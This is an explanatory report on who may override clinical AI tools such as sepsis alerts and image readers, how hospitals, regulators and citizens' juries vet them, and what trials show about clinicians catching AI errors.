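# Clinician override and pre-deployment vetting of AI in healthcare

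## What do override and vetting mean in clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software built with machine learning that informs or carries out patient care. Hospitals use it to predict which patients are about to deteriorate, read scans, write up consultations and, more recently, phone patients before a procedure. All of these tools make mistakes, so hospitals, regulators and professional bodies have to decide who may overrule a tool when it fails and who must approve it before it reaches patients.

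An override is a clinician's decision, for one patient, to act against an AI output or reverse something the AI has done. In vetting, a body that can refuse a tool or attach conditions reviews it before anyone uses it on patients. Both terms are often used too broadly, for example when a nurse complains about an alert but still follows it, which is not an override, or when a committee reviews a purchase but can only comment on it, which is not vetting.

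### The main kinds of tool

Risk prediction tools use data in the medical record to calculate the chance that something will go wrong for a patient. A familiar example is the alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that scores every patient for sepsis and shows a nurse or doctor an on-screen warning when the score passes a set level.

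Image readers are AI tools that look for disease in scans. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and sees a benign cyst, which the AI tool flags as highly suspicious for cancer. Following the tool could lead to a needless biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to complete extra documentation and reassure the patient, and is exposed to liability if the tool turns out to be right.

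Much of the work language models do in hospitals looks clerical, such as writing notes, summaries and draft replies to patients' messages, but mistakes in it can affect patients' care. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, imagine a doctor who is seeing a breathless patient and gets a fluent summary of the history that leaves out a recent change of medication. The summary contains no recommendation for the doctor to reject, so the doctor has to notice the omission.

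Agents carry out tasks in several steps and can act without waiting for a clinician. At Mount Sinai in New York, an agent called Sofiya calls patients before a heart-stenting procedure to give instructions and answer questions, which nurses used to do. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the head of the unit credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months, while a Mount Sinai nurse testified that nurses still have to check its work. A clinician can ignore a recommendation, but an agent may already have started on a task. Overseeing an agent therefore requires knowing what it has done and what it will do next, according to *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*.

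### Overriding, suspending, withdrawing

People who call for "a human in the loop" can mean quite different powers. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, use that phrase for people who can intervene in AI-based decisions, and "human-in-command" for people who decide when and how to use a system. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means.

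Rank matters a good deal in practice when a clinician wants to override an AI system, although the power formally belongs to whichever clinician is treating the patient. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure whose arrival set off a sepsis flag. The charge nurse ordered intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and knew that her kidneys could not clear the fluid. He refused, but the charge nurse insisted. A doctor who overheard the argument settled it by ordering dopamine, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

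In a similar situation, Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, deferred to a sepsis alert she doubted, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. She understood that overriding it would require a doctor's approval and could bring discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test came back negative. UC Davis replied that it recommends such protocols but does not require them, and that it disciplines nurses only for overrides "blatantly against standards of care". Beebe and the hospital thus had different understandings of nurses' power to override. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, asserts a right for nurses and other clinicians to override AI within their scope of practice.

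Hospitals can also build nurses' judgment into the alert process. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department where sepsis alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. They forwarded about 55% of alerts to a doctor. Deaths fell after the launch, and the researchers suspect that this arrangement helped, though they cannot separate its effect from other causes. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, an override can protect patients only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, and has both the authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Beebe said that she did not have enough authority and could not know why the algorithm had flagged her patient.

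Stop authority is the power to suspend a tool for a ward, a hospital or everyone. A clinician can override a single wrong alert, but suspending the tool requires evidence of a pattern, which a clinician with a handful of patients may not see. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Daily alerts were 43% higher three weeks after the first Covid-19 case than three weeks before it, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. They argue that even accurate alerts can disrupt care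 when staff are stretched.

Inside a hospital, managers or an AI governance committee usually have the authority to stop an AI tool. The committee is a standing, cross-functional body that approves, restricts or withdraws such tools. Committees meet too rarely to handle emergencies, so someone must be able to stop a tool between meetings. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, describe a hypothetical breast cancer tool and give a named clinical lead the power to disable its recommendations at once, leaving only the patient data on display. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk will have to suspend it and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. This duty does not yet apply to hospitals. An annotated text of *Article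 26* gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices.

Withdrawal from the market is the broadest form of stop authority, and neither clinicians nor hospitals hold it. A manufacturer can withdraw its own product, and a regulator can force it to. Market surveillance authorities have this power in the EU, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has it in the United States, for software that counts as a medical device. A hospital can stop using a product only for its own patients. UC Davis Health, for example, tried a wearable sensor that tracked vital signs on a bone marrow transplant unit and dropped it after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors, but other hospitals could still buy it.

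### Who vets, and who only advises

Price's *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) divides the governance of medical AI among central reviewers such as the FDA, the hospital about to use the product, and the clinician. The first two do the vetting. A regulator reviews a product once for all buyers, against the maker's stated use. A hospital checks whether it will work with its own patients, equipment and staff. In Europe, a medical device needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements, before it can be sold. Dennstädt and colleagues call that mark "a prerequisite, not a substitute" for the hospital's own check. They also note that the AI Act does not require hospitals to have a governance committee, although having one is good practice.

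Many clinical AI tools never undergo regulatory review. Toro-Tobon notes that image readers in radiology count as medical devices, whereas emergency departments' risk scores are often home-grown and unregulated, and the language models in primary care are often general-purpose products that no medical regulator has reviewed. Only the hospital vets these unreviewed tools. In the Scientific American feature, Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, said that AI, unlike drugs, has no single gatekeeper, and that hospitals often have to validate tools on their own.

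A third kind of body, the policy council, gives advice. The term has no settled definition, but it can describe a mixed group of healthcare stakeholders who deliberate and recommend rules for AI. Examples include citizens' juries, hospitals' patient advisory councils, professional associations' task forces, international consensus panels and government-appointed expert groups. Two British citizens' juries on AI each brought 18 people together for five days. None of these bodies approves tools, so a hospital that has consulted one still needs a decision from its own committee and, where the law requires it, from the regulator.

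The reverse also holds, according to Liu and Liu (2026) in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*. They argue that regulatory clearance, committee approval and public participation establish different things, so more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Software that sorts referrals by urgency can be accurate, lawful and approved even though nobody has justified its definition of "urgent" to the people it moves down the queue. Liu and Liu propose that public representatives only advise on minor uses of AI, but have formal power to demand reconsideration or pause the tool when its use is high-impact or unavoidable. A council with that power would hold stop authority as well as advise. Liu and Liu say the proposal still needs testing.

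### Why approval depends on override

The prospect of clinician override can make an imperfect AI tool easier to approve, because a committee can argue that a clinician will check every output. In Dennstädt and colleagues' breast cancer example, a committee learns that the developer trained a tool mostly on North American and European patients, so it may do worse for patients of Asian or African descent, who are common at the hospital. The committee cannot change the model, but it approves the tool, tells clinicians to apply extra scrutiny to those patients, and logs the overrides. Dennstädt and colleagues also suggest in the same guide that a tool under close human oversight may need only a lighter assessment of its effect on patients' rights.

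*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which reviews 41 policy documents, criticizes policymakers for responding to worries that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair by letting staff overrule it. Most of the evidence suggests that people are poor at telling good outputs from bad ones. The promise of oversight therefore leaves the algorithm's flaws in place while removing the pressure to fix them, and when harm follows, front-line staff get the blame instead of the officials who chose the system. The paper argues that if an agency trusts a tool so little that it counts on frequent overrides, it should improve the tool or stop using it.

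Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no warning appeared. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality research, warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant when a model rarely errs, and so fail to catch the few errors it makes.

The paper's argument about government may apply less directly to hospitals. Its main cases come from courts, policing and child welfare, and even there it cites child welfare staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A nurse also has an advantage over a judge with a score for future offending, because the nurse can examine the patient. In Hart's case, the catheter was in plain view. But medical writers have independently raised much the same worry. Toro-Tobon calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can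 care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. A Lancet viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), describes oversight that often becomes cursory approval under time pressure. Experiments with clinicians can test how often that happens. Whatever the rate, a committee that relies on overrides when approving a tool should first find out whether its staff have the knowledge, time and authority to make them.

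### The sepsis alert and how it fails

The most widely studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the American medical records company Epic released in 2018. Epic replaced it with a second version in 2022, after outside studies had found the original inaccurate. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems.

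The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital picks the score that sets off an alert. Given one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, the new version scores the first higher between 82% and 92% of the time, depending on the health system, and it did better than the old version at every one. But the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so one hospital cannot safely use another's cut-off.

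At that cut-off the model misses 40% of cases by design, and lowering the cut-off brings more false alarms. The model also needs a blood count to work reliably in the first hour, so some patients never get a usable score in time, including 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a further, theoretical problem in which software rates a patient as low risk merely because few tests have been ordered, and the rating then discourages the doctor from ordering more. When no alert appears, clinicians have nothing to override and have to suspect sepsis unprompted.

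**False alarms** make up most of a sepsis model's alerts, even when the model is fairly accurate, because sepsis is uncommon even in hospital. In Michigan's figures, about 41 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 25 of them. It also flags 163 (17%) of the other 959, so only 13% of the 188 patients with an alert have or will get sepsis. Override suits false alarms best, since a clinician can examine the patient and decline to treat. But each check takes time, and staff who see false alarms all day stop looking. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the model's first version in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

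According to the same article, the first version identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent ability to predict came from doctors' own suspicions, already recorded in their orders. The second version does better. Its correct alerts came before clinicians' first response by a median of 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan. At Oregon Health & Science University, though, at least a quarter of the correct alerts gave clinicians no head start, and overriding a late alert does not recover the lost time.

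A model can work worse for one group of patients than for another. Wong and colleagues checked the second version by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major gaps beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. But Obermeyer found racial bias in algorithms that health systems use to screen 100 million people or more a year. Pan and colleagues observe that a doctor can hardly detect such bias at the bedside, because each score looks plausible by itself. The error shows up only when somebody compares results across groups, which a hospital can do before launch.

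## What do clinicians, patients and officials want when they deliberate together?

Policy councils on health AI have met in Australia, Ireland, the United States and the UK since 2023. Most of their members want clinicians to have the final say over each patient's care, and want a body independent of the developer to check a tool before anyone uses it on patients. The councils have proposed regulators, charters, licences and labels for this vetting, but have said little about which clinicians may override a tool or what protects a nurse who does.

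### Citizens' juries in Australia and Ireland

A citizens' jury is a small group of people, chosen to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence on a question and then vote on recommendations. In *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) asked a jury of 30 adults under what circumstances, if any, the Australian health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. A recruitment agency wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen households and got 109 eligible replies. It picked jurors from these at random, within quotas for gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. It excluded anyone who worked on AI or in a clinical job, so no doctors or nurses sat on the jury.

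The process took 18 days in March and April 2023. Jurors read a handbook with four case studies, watched talks by four experts and questioned them, then spent three days together in Sydney writing recommendations in their own words. A recommendation passed if at least 24 jurors supported it. Fifteen passed, 13 of them unanimously. In one of the two disputes, about bias, the jury wanted training data to reflect Australia's diversity, but one juror objected that a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better.

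The jury mainly asked for a national charter for health AI and an independent body to run it. Every stakeholder group would have a seat, and the chair would have no ties to the health system or to investors. A regulator would still approve individual tools, but the jury said each tool must do at least as well as current care and keep doing so at regular checks.

The jury made no recommendation on when clinicians may overrule an AI tool, although jurors had worried in discussion that clinicians would grow complacent about AI's failings and lose their skills. The recommendations closest to that worry were for training before a tool goes live and compulsory reporting of bad outcomes and misuse. The jury also recommended guidelines on patients' rights, including the choice to decline AI. None of these recommendations covers who may suspend a tool.

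The Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry (IPPOSI) ran a similar jury from September to December 2024 on whether Ireland should use more AI in healthcare. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that 371 people completed a detailed application, and an independent process drew 24 of them at random to mirror the census. The jurors heard experts over six online sessions and drafted most of their proposals in one weekend. They voted on a five-point scale from "Love it" to "Loathe it". They passed 25 proposals, each of which needed at least 80% of jurors to choose "Live with it", the midpoint, or better.

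*Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (The Irish Times) reports that the Irish jurors wanted two new offices, a statutory regulator and a separate commissioner. The regulator would set standards, handle licensing, monitor compliance and impose penalties. The commissioner would take complaints from the public, advise on the use of health data and look for ways to tighten compliance. The regulator could presumably refuse licences, which would make it a full vetting body, while the commissioner would mostly advise. The jurors were less specific about override. They said AI "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them", and they wanted contingency plans for when it fails. *Citizens' jury recommends transparency and patient choice around AI use* (Ryan, 2025) reports that they also backed the early use of low-risk tools under human monitoring.

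Both juries required about 80% support, which favours broad statements that nearly everyone can accept. This may be one reason they agreed on a regulator but did not address the details of override. The jurors were also unusual, since only 1.8% of the invited Australian households produced an eligible volunteer and every Irish juror had applied to take part. The briefings may have influenced the results too. The Australian jury's facilitators and the four experts who briefed it are all co-authors of the paper about it. As safeguards, each expert reviewed the others' talks and jurors could ask for more information, but Carter and colleagues accept that different case studies might have produced different judgements.

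### What the British public asked for

In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it. Two public deliberations informed the Commission's work in March and April 2026.

The research company Ipsos ran the larger one for the Health Foundation, a charity, with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, participants put accuracy first and generally expected a tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They saw human oversight as an important safeguard, especially for riskier uses such as diagnosis. They welcomed faster care, but only once accuracy and oversight were in place. They would accept lighter rules for administrative tools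 and wanted regulators to be able to step in after launch.

In the smaller exercise, National Voices, a coalition of health and care charities, sought out people whom consultations tend to miss. It held three two-hour online workshops with 11 people aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. They discussed a note-taking tool, a system for triage and booking, and a diagnostic tool. These 26 people came closer than either jury to asking for stop authority. They wanted clear ways to halt a system when harm emerges, and the carers asked for stop mechanisms and oversight by health professionals. People with a learning disability set firm limits on AI in high-stakes decisions. The young people worried that a health service under pressure would use AI to take shortcuts. The workshops did not settle who would halt a system, and the sample is too small to show how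 common these views are.

### Experts and officials at the table

In 2023, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body for specialists in health data and computing, held four webinars and a two-day workshop on AI that supports clinical decisions. More than 200 clinicians, developers, lawyers, ethicists, officials, religious leaders and patients took part.

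Those 200 people identified problems and suggested solutions, but a sub-group of 27 specialists wrote the recommendations, which are better read as that group's agreed view than as a consensus of all 200. Labkoff, Oladimeji and colleagues (2024) explain in *Toward a responsible future* that the sub-group, who are the paper's authors, met online every week for four months. They used a Delphi process, in which a panel revises its proposals over several rounds until it agrees. Their employers include hospitals, universities, IBM, Microsoft, Pfizer and UnitedHealth Group.

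The specialists' plan for vetting is the most detailed of any council's. Each tool would carry something like a nutrition label, listing its best uses, training data, known biases, version and the training its users need. Its certification would expire after a set time, and the tool would have to be validated again after any change to the software or the training data. A national clearinghouse would collect reports of harm, as the FDA's MedWatch system does for drugs and devices. Labkoff and colleagues also want rigorous approval by a regulator such as the FDA, with randomised trials, before any of this monitoring begins.

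They address override in less detail, but propose that the record show whether a clinician reviewed each recommendation and agreed with it. A hospital that kept such records would have a running count of overrides, which it needs when deciding whether to suspend a tool. The paper also calls for limits on how far software may act without human confirmation, but does not specify them.

A British workshop in February 2026 came closest to a mock policy council, because its participants had to apply their views to particular cases. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees the UK's regulators of health professionals, commissioned the one-day online event. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence* that 17 service users, 16 people from regulators and five others attended. They began in separate groups and mixed in the afternoon. They used a series of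 scenarios to discuss what responsible use requires, who should answer for harm, who should catch faults before launch, and whether to focus on learning or on blame. They did not vote, and the organisers wrote up the discussion.

The organisers of the workshop on how to guide clinicians left out clinicians who use AI, because their professional bodies were attending separate events for the Commission. This limits what the workshop can establish about override.

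Participants were clearest about vetting. In one scenario, a dental practice used a system that could not understand every accent. The group placed most of the responsibility on the developer, but some on the practice for not checking the system before buying and installing it. Across the scenarios, participants thought individual users could not find a tool's faults before launch and should not have to. They didn't trust developers to find the faults alone either. One group wanted a central regulator for AI products, and pointed out that social care has no equivalent of the bodies that assess products for the health service.

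Participants agreed that people must remain the decision-makers but had doubts about how well that would work. A clinician might not recognise that an output is wrong, and one participant asked whether employers would allow a risky tool to be taken out of service.

### What clinicians and patients say separately

Surveys and interviews can reach people whom a council leaves out, but participants don't have to answer opposing views. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. Of those surveyed, 79% said that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Staff also trusted AI less for sicker patients. Three-quarters would trust it for a stable ward patient,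 compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care.

The interviewees wanted to keep control. A nurse practitioner said that with any supportive tool, "you should be able to override the tool's recommendation". A nurse rated their trust in AI at 50% and still worked through the reasoning each time. Ten of the 11 preferred an alert that let them opt in to a suggested change over one that made the change unless they opted out.

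One small exercise complicates the finding about sicker patients. Five doctors and advanced practitioners talked through a case of septic shock. They saw little need for AI in routine steps, such as giving the first fluids, but were more open to it for harder choices, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. The group was too small to prove much, and the two findings are compatible if clinicians want advice on hard decisions but still want to make those decisions themselves.

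These are all stated preferences. The staff volunteered, only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice, and the interviewees judged mock alerts. Several of the researchers also work on the trial that the alerts came from. A clinician may be right that an explanation increases trust but still be no better at spotting a wrong output.

Patients in one American study gave clinicians even more authority. For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine hospital sites in one large network, and interviewed 20 of them. Giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions scored 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Interviewees described the physician as the final decision-maker.

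Stein and colleagues infer that a doctor who overrides AI is providing the oversight patients expect, and so need not tell the patient about the disagreement. The claim about oversight follows from the interviews, but the claim about disclosure is weaker, because the same patients asked for standard procedures for handling disagreements between clinicians and AI, and gave 4.48 out of 5 to the statement that all patients should be told how AI is used in their care. The patients were also unrepresentative, since 20 of the 21 were white, 17 had a degree, and all had already volunteered to advise a hospital.

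*Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (Mihut, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 287 dentists, lawyers, forensic doctors, health administrators and patient representatives in Romania. About 91% wanted developers to test AI on diverse populations before authorisation, and a similar share wanted legal audits of algorithms. About 88% would not trust a recommendation if they could not verify its reasoning. But only 33% had heard of the EU's AI Act, and 45% gave themselves the lowest possible score for familiarity with AI testing standards. Agreeing that AI should be tested and audited is much easier than saying what a sufficient test would be, so these figures show little more than support for the principle.

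### Should the clinician have the last word?

The most common argument for override is that clinicians know things about the patient that the software does not take into account. Adam Hart's patient, for example, had a dialysis catheter that the sepsis protocol made no allowance for. An emergency physician at Emory complained that recorded vital signs contain "a lot of garbage". Software may accept a false reading that a nurse at the bedside could check by measuring again. Similarly, British carers thought AI would miss emotional context and nuance.

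Patients' trust is another reason to let clinicians override AI. The patients Stein and colleagues interviewed accepted AI only if a clinician they trusted was clearly involved. If that clinician had to follow the software regardless, the patients would be relying on a judgement the clinician had not made.

Among the Romanian respondents, 77% held the treating clinician responsible for a wrong diagnosis made with AI. The greatest fear of prescribers surveyed for *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) was being blamed for an AI system's mistakes. It would be hard to justify blaming clinicians for outputs they had no power to reject.

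*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, applies these arguments to procurement. It recommends that every autonomous system give patients and clinicians a way to demand human review before its output takes effect, and that buyers check for this and reject any system without it, however accurate. On this view, override is partly a design feature that a vetting body can inspect before launch.

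The first argument against leaving safety to individual clinicians is **workload**. People whose online posts are collected in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) question whether clinicians can realistically check large volumes of AI output, and predict that oversight will become a formality. In Smith and Ives' (2026) *If clinicians could be held liable for AI errors*, the organisers of the PSA workshop report that participants feared employers would fill the time AI saves with more patients, leaving too little for checking the AI. One group suggested that professional guidance could help, because a clinician could show it to an employer and insist on time to check.

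Pressure to defer to AI can also come from colleagues and rules. Melissa Beebe followed a sepsis alert she doubted because she believed she could be disciplined for refusing. A right to override is of little use to clinicians who expect to be punished for exercising it, even if their employer says the fear is mistaken.

Clinicians may also not know enough to tell when a tool is wrong. One PSA participant argued that people should not use AI until they are better at the task than the AI. Few clinicians could meet that condition for the best tools, and fewer will as the tools improve.

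Another objection to overrides is that they could make care less consistent. At Emory, 54% of staff agreed that AI reduces variation in clinical decisions. If every clinician overrides the AI at a different point, some of that variation comes back. PSA participants also noted that the risks of a tool depend on the skills of the person using it. Some variation is good because patients differ, so a hospital would have to look at the outcomes of overrides to know whether the variation they caused was helping patients.

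Smith and colleagues warn against making front-line staff into "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for a system they barely control. These objections affect how much a committee can rely on clinician override, but none is a reason to remove it, because clinicians would then be unable to correct even an obvious error.

### One central authority or many local reviews?

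Central vetting appeals to people who trust neither developers nor hospitals to judge their own tools. PSA participants said that no manufacturer should regulate itself. One complained that NHS trusts, the bodies that run English hospitals, adopt whatever standards they want, and another wanted the same agreed AI model across the UK. Small providers are another reason for central vetting. A dentist in a small practice, for example, probably couldn't test a speech system on a wide range of accents. A participant from a body that sets standards for practitioners said that those who work alone often expect their regulator to act as their management, even on matters outside its expertise.

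A central body can also collect reports from many sites. If a tool fails in one clinic, others using it need to know, and one clinic may see too few cases to tell a fault from chance. Labkoff and colleagues propose a clearinghouse for these reasons, and PSA participants suggested something like the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which already takes reports of suspected problems from professionals and the public.

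Speed is the main difficulty. Labkoff and colleagues say that current regulatory tools are too slow to keep up with software that changes often, since the certifier has a new product to assess after each retraining. They suggest that industry standards bodies could act sooner than legislators. But relying on those bodies would give more influence to the companies whose products need checking, which the PSA participants wanted to avoid.

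Local reviewers have the advantage of seeing the tool where staff will use it. The Commission reports evidence from across its consultations that risk depends on staff, workflow and data quality as well as on the software. With the sepsis model, for example, hospitals needed very different cut-offs to catch the same share of cases. Carter and colleagues interpret their jury's recommendations as requiring hospitals and other providers to audit tools for performance and bias in local populations before buying them. A PSA participant proposed a local AI officer to help organisations write safety and complaints policies and train staff.

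But a hospital may be buying a tool to save money, and the managers who want the savings may also sit on the committee that reviews it. Smaller organisations may have nobody qualified to do the review.

Most of the deliberators wanted a central body to set the standard and approve products, providers to check that a product suits their patients, and both to keep monitoring it after launch. In the Romanian survey, 74% wanted European and national authorities to share the regulation of performance checks, while 17% preferred European regulation alone and 7% national regulation alone. That question was about levels of government, so it does not measure support for review by hospitals. The British and Irish participants also wanted the level of scrutiny to match the risk, with less for a booking system than for a diagnostic tool.

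### Where the groups part

The sharpest disagreement is over how strict the rules should be. The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026. Among patients and the public, 77% called the UK's current framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Health professionals leaned towards the public's view, with 52% finding the framework loose and 37% restrictive. The healthcare providers that employ many of them leaned towards industry's, with 38% finding it loose and 48% restrictive. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages describe people and organisations with an interest in the subject, not the country as a whole. The gap between providers and professionals is still relevant because hospital managers and clinicians sit together on AI governance committees.

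Professions also disagree about who should carry responsibility. In Romania, 46% of lawyers but only 20% of dentists thought the healthcare institution should share responsibility for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis. This is slightly surprising, because sharing the blame would seem to help dentists. Perhaps many of them own or run their practice, so they would bear the institution's share too. Dentists were also less likely than lawyers to support having to obtain a certificate before using AI (52% compared with 79%).

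Patients differ on whether they should be able to refuse AI. The American advisers were close to neutral on a right to opt out, with a score of 3.33 out of 5. The Australian jurors wanted patients to be free to decline AI, and the groups that National Voices convened wanted to be able to opt out where needed and speak to a person. The American group was well educated and already involved with its hospitals, while National Voices had sought out people who often struggle to get care. This may explain much of the gap, though the groups were also asked different questions.

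These studies seldom compare nurses with doctors on override. Darla and colleagues interviewed six nurses but left nurses out of the septic shock exercise because its treatment decisions might fall outside their scope of practice. But in many hospitals nurses are the first to see a sepsis alert, and Hart's dispute was about a treatment decision, whether to give fluids. A rule that "the clinician" has the final say would not have settled it, because Hart and the charge nurse who overruled him were both clinicians.

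## Do clinicians correct AI errors when they are free to overrule it?

Clinicians who are free to overrule AI correct some of its errors, but they also reject some of its correct advice. In most experiments that allow the comparison, clinicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. Overruling the AI improves on its accuracy only if clinicians correct more errors than they introduce. An accurate AI leaves few errors to correct, so even a few wrong overrides can cancel the benefit.

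### The break-even point

Suppose an AI tool gives the right answer with probability *a*. A clinician reviews every answer, corrects a share *c* of the tool's errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct answers. Their joint accuracy is then

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose an AI tool is right with probability *a*, and a clinician corrects a fraction *c* of its errors but wrongly overrides a fraction *w* of its correct answers. The final decision is then right with probability *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. The first term is the correct answers the clinician leaves alone, and the second is the errors the clinician corrects. The tool alone would be right with probability *a*, so override makes decisions more accurate only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*.

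If a tool is right 90% of the time and a clinician corrects half its errors, the clinician fixes 50 of the 100 errors the tool makes in 1,000 cases. If the clinician also wrongly overturns 4% of the 900 correct answers, that adds 36 errors, and joint accuracy is 91.4%. At 8%, it adds 72 errors, and joint accuracy falls to 87.8%, which is worse than using the tool alone. The break-even point is about 5.6%, or 50 of the 900 correct answers. If the clinician still corrects half the errors, the break-even point falls to 2.6% for a tool that is right 95% of the time and 1% for one that is right 98% of the time.

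The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but missing sepsis can kill a patient, while a needless blood test usually does little damage. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a safety test for medical AI, counts a moderate harm as 8 times a mild one and a severe harm as 24 times. Suppose every error the clinician catches would have caused severe harm, and every correct answer the clinician overturns leads to moderate harm. Those weights would triple the break-even point in the example, to about 17%. This is only an illustration, because Wu and colleagues chose the weights to give stable rankings of AI models. But it shows why a hospital might accept many unnecessary overrides of one tool and very few of another.

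The formula also leaves out the time that checking takes, and it treats *c* and *w* as fixed, though both can change with workload or the tool's reputation. It compares the clinician-AI pair only with the AI alone, so a hospital that would never let the tool act alone also needs to know how well clinicians do without the tool.

### When the AI is wrong

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors catch a language model's errors in a randomised trial in Pakistan, published in NEJM AI in 2026. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as the usual references. Half the physicians received the model's original recommendations, while the other half received a set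 in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports that physicians given real AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with real recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

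These scores are averages over all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was presumably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice. The AI made errors in half the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and this could have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be at work. If so, the trial understates the problem.

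Doctors can agree with an AI's wrong answer because the same symptoms misled both, rather than because of automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separated these causes by comparing consultations in which doctors could and could not see the AI's suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and an assistant built on GPT-4o listened to all of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same error 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

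Only the 17-point difference could be automation bias, and with so few cases it could also be chance. Overall, seeing the suggestions helped the doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately hard, the unaided doctors had no reference materials, and at least one author was affiliated with the assistant's maker.

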